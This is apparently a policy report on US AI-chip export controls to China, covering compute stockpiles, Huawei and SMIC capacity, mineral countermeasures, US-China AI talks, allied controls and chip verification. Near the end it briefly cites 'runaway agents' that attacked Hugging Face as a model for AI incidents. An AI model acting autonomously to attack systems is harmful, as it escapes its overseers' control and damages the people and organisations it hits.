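A ban on new chips doesn't affect the chips a company already has. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021, a year before the first controls, according to Fortune (2025). His hedge fund, High-Flyer, stockpiled 10,000 A100s, according to Lily Yu's profile of DeepSeek. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could also legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good for training as the controlled chips.

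Old chips keep working for years, but they make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power, which Stanford HAI estimates has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips that starts at 10 per cent of the world total falls to 3 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after two.

The gap in chip quality also grows over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a country limited to one generation of chips falls behind by a factor of 2^(t / 1.43) after t years, or about 1.6 after one year and 7 after four. A control can therefore have little effect at first and a large one later, even if the rule doesn't change.

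### What DeepSeek's R1 was said to prove

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it an "AI Sputnik moment", and many commentators took the release as proof that the controls had failed. Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had obtained its chips before the controls took effect or through gaps in the early rules. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which R1 was built, on H800s.

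This reply is sound but incomplete. R1 showed that the 2022 rule had a loophole, which BIS had closed fifteen months before R1's release. But V3's final training run needed so little computing power that no plausible control would keep a country from assembling it. R1 was also evidence that clever engineers can get close to the frontier with a modest cluster.

DeepSeek's later experience gives more support to the defenders. In 2025 it tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, Liang said, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," and put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. Zhang Yushuo, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing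 Resources*, adds that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Liang was also seeking investment, which gave him a reason to emphasize a shortage of computing power, but he was unlikely to exaggerate to investors how far behind he was. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also said that his larger competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

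### Training, serving and experimenting

A developer needs computing power to train its main model, to serve users, and to run the experiments that show what to train next. The controls affect these uses unequally, partly because Huawei's chips are better at some of them. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes about three Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's best chip, for serving users and eight to ten for frontier training.

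Chinese companies can nevertheless complete a large training run on their own chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model uses about 48 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Each parameter needs about six operations per token, so the run took

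6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

This is a tenth of the old American reporting threshold, and LongCat is weaker than the leading models. A run ten times larger is also possible in theory. The Horinger data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in 48 days at the 30 per cent utilisation that Huawei has reported for a large run. With Cunningham's allowance for failures and restarts, the run would take two to four months.

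Serving users is also manageable for DeepSeek. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Ascend chips allocated to it could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with its larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they ran mainly the smaller one. Demand is between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day.

The shortage probably harms experiments most. Cunningham thinks the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model. A run on the scale of Kimi K3 would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, so the whole programme would take at least 245 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically complete the final run in five days and the programme in 25. An American laboratory with those chips could therefore try nearly ten times as many ideas as its Chinese competitor in the same time.

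The controls delay new discoveries more than they stop anyone from using existing ones, because a Chinese company needs far fewer experiments to reproduce a method once other developers have shown that it works. The controls therefore keep China behind but do not prevent it from building dangerous models. They protect most against abilities that American companies have not reached either.

### Huawei's chips and the factories behind them

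Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed, Ascend 950DT and B300 (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
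| Memory bandwidth of the same chips (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes this year. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would exceed what China could produce domestically until at least 2028.

High-bandwidth memory is the immediate limit on Huawei's output. In the last months of 2024, before the American controls on this memory took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips that year, of which 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, 750,000 will use a slower kind, and only 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth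 memory alone, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, although Chinese memory production is growing fast.

The other limit is lithography. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slow and adds to the cost. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

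Large chips are especially hard for SMIC because of its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, with D defects per square millimetre, a chip of area A has a yield of

yield = e^(−D × A).

SMIC's yields are a commercial secret, so Epoch AI uses a hypothetical case. If 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, SMIC's process has about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, and only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. On the same assumption, SMIC's yield for these would be 18 per cent, though TSMC reportedly made many of them. The Ascend 950 uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, for which the yield would be 35 per cent. The smaller pieces give Huawei roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer,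 but the resulting chip is less powerful.

Huawei partly compensates by joining thousands of chips into one system, and its software is improving. In April, Baptista, Wang and Pan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Huawei's chips. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei's newest system was comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and that the main difficulty was making enough systems.

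### Whether the controls caused the self-sufficiency drive

China's national chip fund began eight years before the controls, so the controls cannot have started the drive for self-sufficiency, though they might have accelerated it. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The size of the rounds therefore grew by roughly 8 per cent a year before the controls and 11 per cent a year over the period in which they arrived.

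These figures suggest a modest acceleration, not a sudden change. They are a crude test because they leave out local governments and private companies. Washington's earlier actions against ZTE and Huawei had also already influenced the 2019 round.

The controls probably changed customers' behaviour more than the state's. Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy domestic AI chips or memory while they could get better foreign ones. In 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory. CXMT's monthly capacity for high-bandwidth memory was 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. A worldwide memory shortage would have encouraged some of this anyway, and Beijing has also pressed companies not to buy American chips.

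The controls created these customers for SMIC, but they also keep it from buying the machines it needs to serve them. Without the controls, SMIC might have had fewer orders for AI chips but better equipment to make them. Critics who blame the controls for China's progress in chips consider only the added demand, and Epoch AI's forecast suggests that the equipment restrictions will have the larger effect until at least 2030.

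### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese developers also have much less capital. According to *US vs China*, a website that compiles figures from Stanford's AI Index, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. State funding narrows the difference by an unknown amount. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

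Liang told investors that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even with the $7.4 billion it had just raised. That is surprising if he meant only the final training run. On Cunningham's figures, 50,000 GB300s could train a model of that size on 35 trillion tokens in about 40 days. At roughly $40,000 each, the chips would cost $2 billion. Buildings, experiments and more training text would add a great deal, but access to chips seems to be an obstacle as well as money. DeepSeek cannot legally import GB300s at any price, and other Chinese buyers pay smugglers far more than the normal price for them.

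Talent is a weaker explanation. China produced 41 per cent of top AI papers, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Liang blames a shortage of computing power instead. But he also gave investors reasons that have little to do with chips. According to an unofficial transcript that Momentum Works translated, he said that American companies started earlier on high-quality training data, which takes time to produce however much money or hardware a company has. He also complained that China spreads its resources over too many developers.

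The gap in months is surprisingly small given the size of the Chinese disadvantage in computing power. Part of the reason is that better methods quickly reduce the computing power needed to reproduce old results. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts efficiency gains at about 400 per cent a year, which means the same result takes a fifth as much computing power each year. At that rate, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's results after log 20 / log 5 ≈ 1.9 years, or about 22 months. Most public estimates of the gap are less than half that.

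Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, may account for some of the remaining difference. It lets a company benefit from its competitors' experiments without paying for them. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is partly distilled and performs better on tests than in practice. The Decoder suggests distillation as one reason the model is weak at cyber exploits, since a distilled model may learn to give good answers without acquiring all the ability behind them. Distillation also makes the controls look less effective than they are, because a distilled model's scores partly reflect work done on American chips.

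American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expects that a crackdown and the export controls could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The crackdown coincides with the new limits on rented chips, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

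## China's countermeasures and its AI talks with the United States

China makes no AI chips that American developers need, but it refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths. Since 2023 it has controlled exports of these materials under rules that increasingly resemble the American controls on chips. China has also held occasional talks with the United States about AI, and the record of those talks is one test of the critics' claim that chip controls destroy cooperation.

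### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

In July 2023, nine months after the first American chip rule, China announced that companies would need a licence to export gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so the measure posed little direct threat to Nvidia, but it gave Beijing a way to hurt other American industries. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, and a day later China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

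China's rules of October 2025 went much further. On 29 September BIS had issued its "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions on listed foreign companies to any business they own at least half of. Ten days later China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. The controls covered even goods that had never been in China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain products, such as magnets and parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value.

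A separate test covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. It resembled the American foreign direct product rule, even though China's foreign ministry objects to American "long-arm jurisdiction". Chinese officials would have turned down military users as a rule, and reviewed case by case any application connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses.

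The part of China's October rules that covered foreign-made goods was due to start in December 2025 but never did. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea in late October. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to suspend the October rules worldwide and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The United States cut some tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended the affiliates rule for a year.

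The White House was premature in calling the general licences "the de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing in May listed a new Chinese promise to deal with shortages of rare earths and other minerals. In September, American officials were still complaining that deliveries fell short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

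The truce was due to expire in November 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, and left the dispute over technology restrictions for later. China has only suspended its October rules, so it can reinstate them without drafting new ones.

### Trading chip rules for magnets

Tightening an embargo is riskier when the target can withhold something in return, as China could by 2025. American carmakers and weapons manufacturers needed Chinese magnets, and Chinese developers and chip factories needed American chips, software and machines. Each government could close some of the other's production lines, so each had a reason to offer to ease its own controls if the other did the same.

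The chip rules soon became part of the bargaining. In May 2025, during a dispute over slow deliveries of magnets, Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China had agreed to speed up deliveries. Later that month Lutnick said that the return of the H20 was part of the same magnet deal. In the November truce, the United States suspended the affiliates rule as part of a package that also covered soybeans and port fees.

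These trades complicate any plan to use the controls to make AI safer. Belfield and Salib both propose that Washington offer relief from a chip shortage in return for limits on dangerous development, but it cannot offer relief it has already traded away. China's access to chips came to depend on whether it shipped magnets, not on how it developed AI. A Chinese official who wanted more chips would have learned that restricting mineral exports works, and would have had no evidence that testing models does.

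The limits on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and on extreme ultraviolet machines have so far remained in place during the negotiations. Neither of the two White House fact sheets mentions a change to the limits on AI chips. Washington also restricted rented chips in November 2026, when less than two months of the truce remained.

### Licensed chips that Beijing kept out

China has also responded to the controls by turning down some of the chips they allow. In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, partly because Lutnick's remark about addiction had angered them. The episode is a problem for plans to verify where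 chips are, because the features an inspector would want also give Beijing a security reason to refuse the chips.

The H200 met more resistance. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 chips in all. In July an American trade official said that very few had reached China or Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. The large internet companies that had received about 10,000 each by November had taken only 13 per cent of their allowance.

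American officials describe this as China's choice. Fudan University quotes Trump saying in May that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If hundreds of thousands of H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, however, Chinese companies probably wanted more chips than their government would let them have.

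Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. That request can be consistent with refusing the H200, since Beijing may want better chips, or the machines to make its own, while keeping Huawei's customers from returning to Nvidia.

For much of 2026, Chinese customs officers did more than American licensing officers to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres. This had the same effect on computing power as a stricter American rule, but Beijing acted to protect its chip industry and showed no sign of wanting to limit AI.

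### The reply to the November 2026 rule

BIS issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed it the same day with the words "not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

China responded on Tuesday. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", as Global Times translates it, and in the same statement asked Washington to return to consultation. A foreign ministry spokesman promised "necessary steps", Xinhua reports. Neither ministry named a measure or set a date.

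China appears to have taken no countermeasure in the two and a half weeks to early December. It answered the memory controls of December 2024 in one day and the affiliates rule in ten, so the delay is mild evidence that Beijing has decided to hold back, at least for now. It has reasons to wait, since the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, the truce runs until 10 January, and the new rule's grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February.

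Beijing did carry out threats in other disputes in 2026. In June it imposed export controls on ten American firms, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). In August, in response to measures by American communications and homeland security agencies, it tightened controls on drone parts, opened an investigation into imported office equipment and penalised several American organisations. The commerce ministry called this response restrained (Global Times, 2026, *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*).

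When BIS moved to close a gap in the chip rules shortly before that, the ministry only protested. In a statement reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), it asked Washington to correct its practices but made no threats. Beijing may save retaliation for measures that surprise it, or it may want to leave the chip dispute for the presidents to discuss, but two chip rules are too few to tell.

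### Chip rules and AI talks side by side

AI talks with China have not consistently stopped after the United States tightened chip controls and resumed after it loosened them, as we would expect if the controls destroyed cooperation.

| Period | Chip controls | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and closes the A800 loophole | A month later, the presidents agree to hold official talks |
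| May 2024 | Washington revokes some licences to supply Huawei | A week later, officials meet in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory in December | In November, the presidents endorse human control of nuclear weapons |
| January–April 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; licence requirement for the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | No bilateral talks; China proposes a world AI body |
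| January 2026 | BIS opens the way to H200 sales | No official talks until May |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the rules cover Chinese companies' foreign units | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Xi seeks looser controls | Talks in New York; agreement in Washington on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | The rule on rented chips takes effect on the 19th | The presidents discuss guardrails in Shenzhen on the same day |

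The Geneva talks were the first official meeting between the two governments on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese side objected strongly to the chip controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and set up no project. The controls did interfere with the talks, in that they gave the Chinese delegation another subject to raise. But China still attended, and three months later its account of a meeting with the American national security adviser pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

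That second round did not take place before Biden left office, and the talks then lapsed for more than a year. Accounts of this gap, the only long one in the record, describe the reluctance as mainly Washington's, although the gap began in a period of new restrictions, which seems to support the critics. A former Biden official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found it uninterested. That official is not a neutral witness, but Geopolitechs also describes the Trump administration as lukewarm.

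During the gap, China set up an institution of its own. In July 2025, less than two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Roytburg reports that it began work a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a clear reference to the chip controls. The critics' case looks stronger here than in the bilateral talks, because countries that resent the controls now have a body in which to organise. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that states might set up rival institutions. But China has other motives for leading such a body, and it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance in any case.

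Alarm in both capitals at Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, apparently revived the bilateral talks in 2026, according to officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Bessent said in May that one purpose of the talks would be to keep such models away from "non-state actors", the shared interest that Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise.

Diplomats and security officials led the meeting in Geneva. In the new talks, AI came up during economic consultations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The same people now discuss AI incidents, tariffs and rare earths. That makes it easier for either government to link chips to safety if it wants to, but also for a trade dispute to interrupt the talks about AI.

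The Shenzhen meeting is the strongest evidence that controls and talks can coexist. China had threatened retaliation two days earlier, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The presidents still met for an hour, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

### Whether the January loosening bought cooperation

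The H200 decision offers little evidence that easing chip controls earns goodwill from China, as supporters of chip sales might hope. Official AI talks resumed only four months later, and reports attributed this to Mythos. The US trade representative, quoted by Fudan University, said chip controls were "not a major topic" in Beijing, and Trump first said that they "didn't come up". Neither side said that China saw the H200 decision as a favour to repay.

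The chip offer was also a poor test of the idea, because Washington asked for no safety measure in return and Beijing turned most of the chips away. An offer of chips that China wanted, with a clear condition attached, might produce a different result. In September, however, Xi agreed to the incident channel even though he had asked for looser controls and did not get them, so he evidently did not treat looser controls as a condition for talking.

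Chip controls have not made talks impossible, as the strongest form of the critics' claim holds, since talks went ahead even when Washington tightened the controls in the same week. The controls may still have kept the talks shallow, but nobody can observe what the two governments would have agreed without them. The American president, the trade dispute and the AI models all changed over the same few years, and there have been too few meetings to separate the effects of these changes from those of the controls by comparing dates.

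Some evidence supports the weaker claim. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the American industry's slowdown proposal as fearmongering, and Amodei had paired his version of that proposal with a call for tighter chip controls. Geopolitechs thinks China saw the Geneva meeting largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, so its attendance is little evidence of a willingness to limit AI.

But the United States has also limited the talks for its own reasons. In May, Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to adopt guardrails "when we are competing with each other". In September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An administration with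 these views would probably resist a binding agreement even without chip export controls.

Edelman takes part in unofficial talks on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says the talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. On that view, a chip rule does limited damage to them because there was little trust to lose.

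### How firm the agreements are

The November 2024 statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, has the clearest wording. It is a political declaration without inspections, and each country need only refrain from something its own generals would probably oppose. But it contains a specific sentence that both presidents endorsed, and most of the later agreements do not.

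After the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI. The White House left AI out of its list of results, though Trump and Bessent had both mentioned talks in interviews.

The September agreement is firmer because both governments announced it (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. It is unclear what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November, but there has been no clear public sign that it took place, unless the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counts.

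If runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. A quick explanation through a working channel could prevent retaliation. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, doubts the value of such a hotline because earlier crisis channels worked badly. One such channel, the two militaries' working group on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* objects that the presidents' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models and follow up. Even a good channel would only help to contain accidents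 and would not slow any developer down.

The results of the Shenzhen meeting are the least certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details. Reports of the understanding on military AI come from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

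Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version but might comply with the second. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Their armed forces therefore have no common text that specifies which version applies.

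## Allies, third countries and the path to an agreed regime

Even a detailed agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from the governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where the main chip suppliers are based. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control much of their trade without their consent, but their consent still affects how long the controls last and how easily the controls could become a regime that China might join.

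### What the Netherlands and Japan control

Dutch restrictions on China began before the American chip rules. In 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a Chinese customer. Chinese factories could still buy ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines. SMIC uses them to make Huawei's AI chips.

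After the October 2022 rule, American officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan to close this gap, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, coating and etching silicon. Dutch controls on the more advanced immersion machines followed in September. Both countries require licences instead of banning sales, and neither named China as the target.

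The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its technology out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Neither these aims nor the conditions in BIS's rules concern how carefully anyone develops AI. The timing suggests American pressure, but the Dutch have since acted partly to protect their own authority. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over two older models of ASML's immersion lithography machines when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Netherlands put those machines under its own licensing, which barely affected ASML's sales but returned the decisions to Dutch officials.

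### Taiwan, South Korea and the reward for matching controls

Taiwan has its own reason to fear a stronger Chinese military, and in June 2025 it began requiring government approval for exports to Huawei and SMIC. But the most important limit on Taiwan's chip industry comes from the United States, which reportedly ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers after a TSMC-made chip was found in a Huawei processor.

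South Korea takes part mainly by complying with American rules. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and need American permission to bring in equipment. In 2025 Washington withdrew their open-ended permission and moved them to annual approvals. Annual approval gives the United States a regular opportunity to demand more, but South Korea's compliance does not show that it shares the policy's aims.

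BIS has sometimes rewarded countries for agreeing to controls. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption let governments that had their own controls keep authority over their exporters, which is closer to a shared system than anything in the rules on chips.

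### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would replace that reward with a deadline, giving allies 150 days to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones. Otherwise, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) identifies the main targets as immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China.

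Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a limit on servicing can affect machines that China bought years ago. A chip keeps working without its seller's support, but a factory that loses ASML's engineers will gradually lose output. Negotiators have softened the bill's limits on servicing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

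The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua, which reported the rejection, has an interest in publicising a quarrel between allies, but other sources also report it. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Dutch government making the same complaint to Politico, and *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) also cites the economic risk to ASML. Sjoerdsma was seeking support from other European governments, and ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the US bill's reach over foreign companies.

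Supporters can answer that uneven controls let Chinese factories stockpile whatever the slowest ally still sells, as happened while Washington negotiated with one government at a time. A common deadline would leave less time for stockpiling. But the Netherlands already restricts the most important machines, and it objects mainly to losing the power to decide for itself. Washington would need Dutch help to catch evasion for years, and a government that feels coerced may do only what the rule strictly requires.

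The MATCH Act had not become law by 4 December. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China denounced the plan in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the act, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, Faisal reports. Sjoerdsma had called separating the MATCH Act from the defence bill his main priority.

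### Countries that buy the chips

The Gulf states have mostly accepted American conditions and bargained over quantity. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before its largest American deals. In November 2025 Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company. By total processing performance, 35,000 B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, equal about 124,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under a month. The conditions cover security and the companies' links to China but not the safety of their models.

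The five countries that BIS named in November 2026 have less to offer in return. Two of them had already tried to meet American concerns. Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls but would not condone companies using Singapore to evade them. Malaysia went further that July by requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. BIS still put both on its list because of the risk of diversion. BIS may have been right about the risk, but listing them gives other governments little reason to expect better access if they tighten their own rules.

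Brazil and Indonesia belong to BRICS, which includes China, and Malaysia and Thailand are partner countries. These governments want American chips without giving up Chinese trade and investment. The November rule makes that harder, and companies in the region are reportedly already losing loans and deliveries over a policy their governments did not negotiate.

Countries in this position might have something to offer both Washington and Beijing. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both governments. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. Such states can delay commitments, align with each side on different issues, or translate between the two sides' standards.

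The argument is that even a model's developer cannot fully explain its behaviour, so outsiders have to rely on tests, audits and certificates. Drug regulators similarly approve some medicines on the evidence of trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work. The United States and China would not trust each other's auditors, but they might both accept a certificate from a competent third country.

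Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for third countries helping with verification. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to work out how to detect nuclear tests by their seismic waves, and the group's work later shaped the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. But seismologists could detect tests from Sweden, while an AI auditor needs access to American and Chinese data centres. A country that depends on Nvidia's chips may also hesitate to find fault with an American company. And a swing state that benefits from leaving both sides unsure of its position has some reason to prolong the uncertainty that an agreement should reduce.

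### Finding and counting chips

An agreed limit on AI development would require ways to learn who holds the chips, where they are and what they are computing. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | How many chips are present | Usable now |
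| Analysis of power and network data | Whether a cluster is training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | Near-term |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing it has done | Needs research and development |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether a declared run took place as described | Needs research and development |
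| Approval codes held by several governments | Whether all of them consented to a run | Speculative |

A registry would assign every advanced chip an ID and record each time it is sold, moved or scrapped, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so officials could register chips where they are made. A registry is also harder than most methods to evade by spreading training over many sites, because it counts chips wherever they are.

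Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 registered chips have disappeared. An inspector who asks to see 300 of the registered chips, chosen at random, has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. If only 100 have disappeared, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, but 100 chips would contribute little to a frontier training run.

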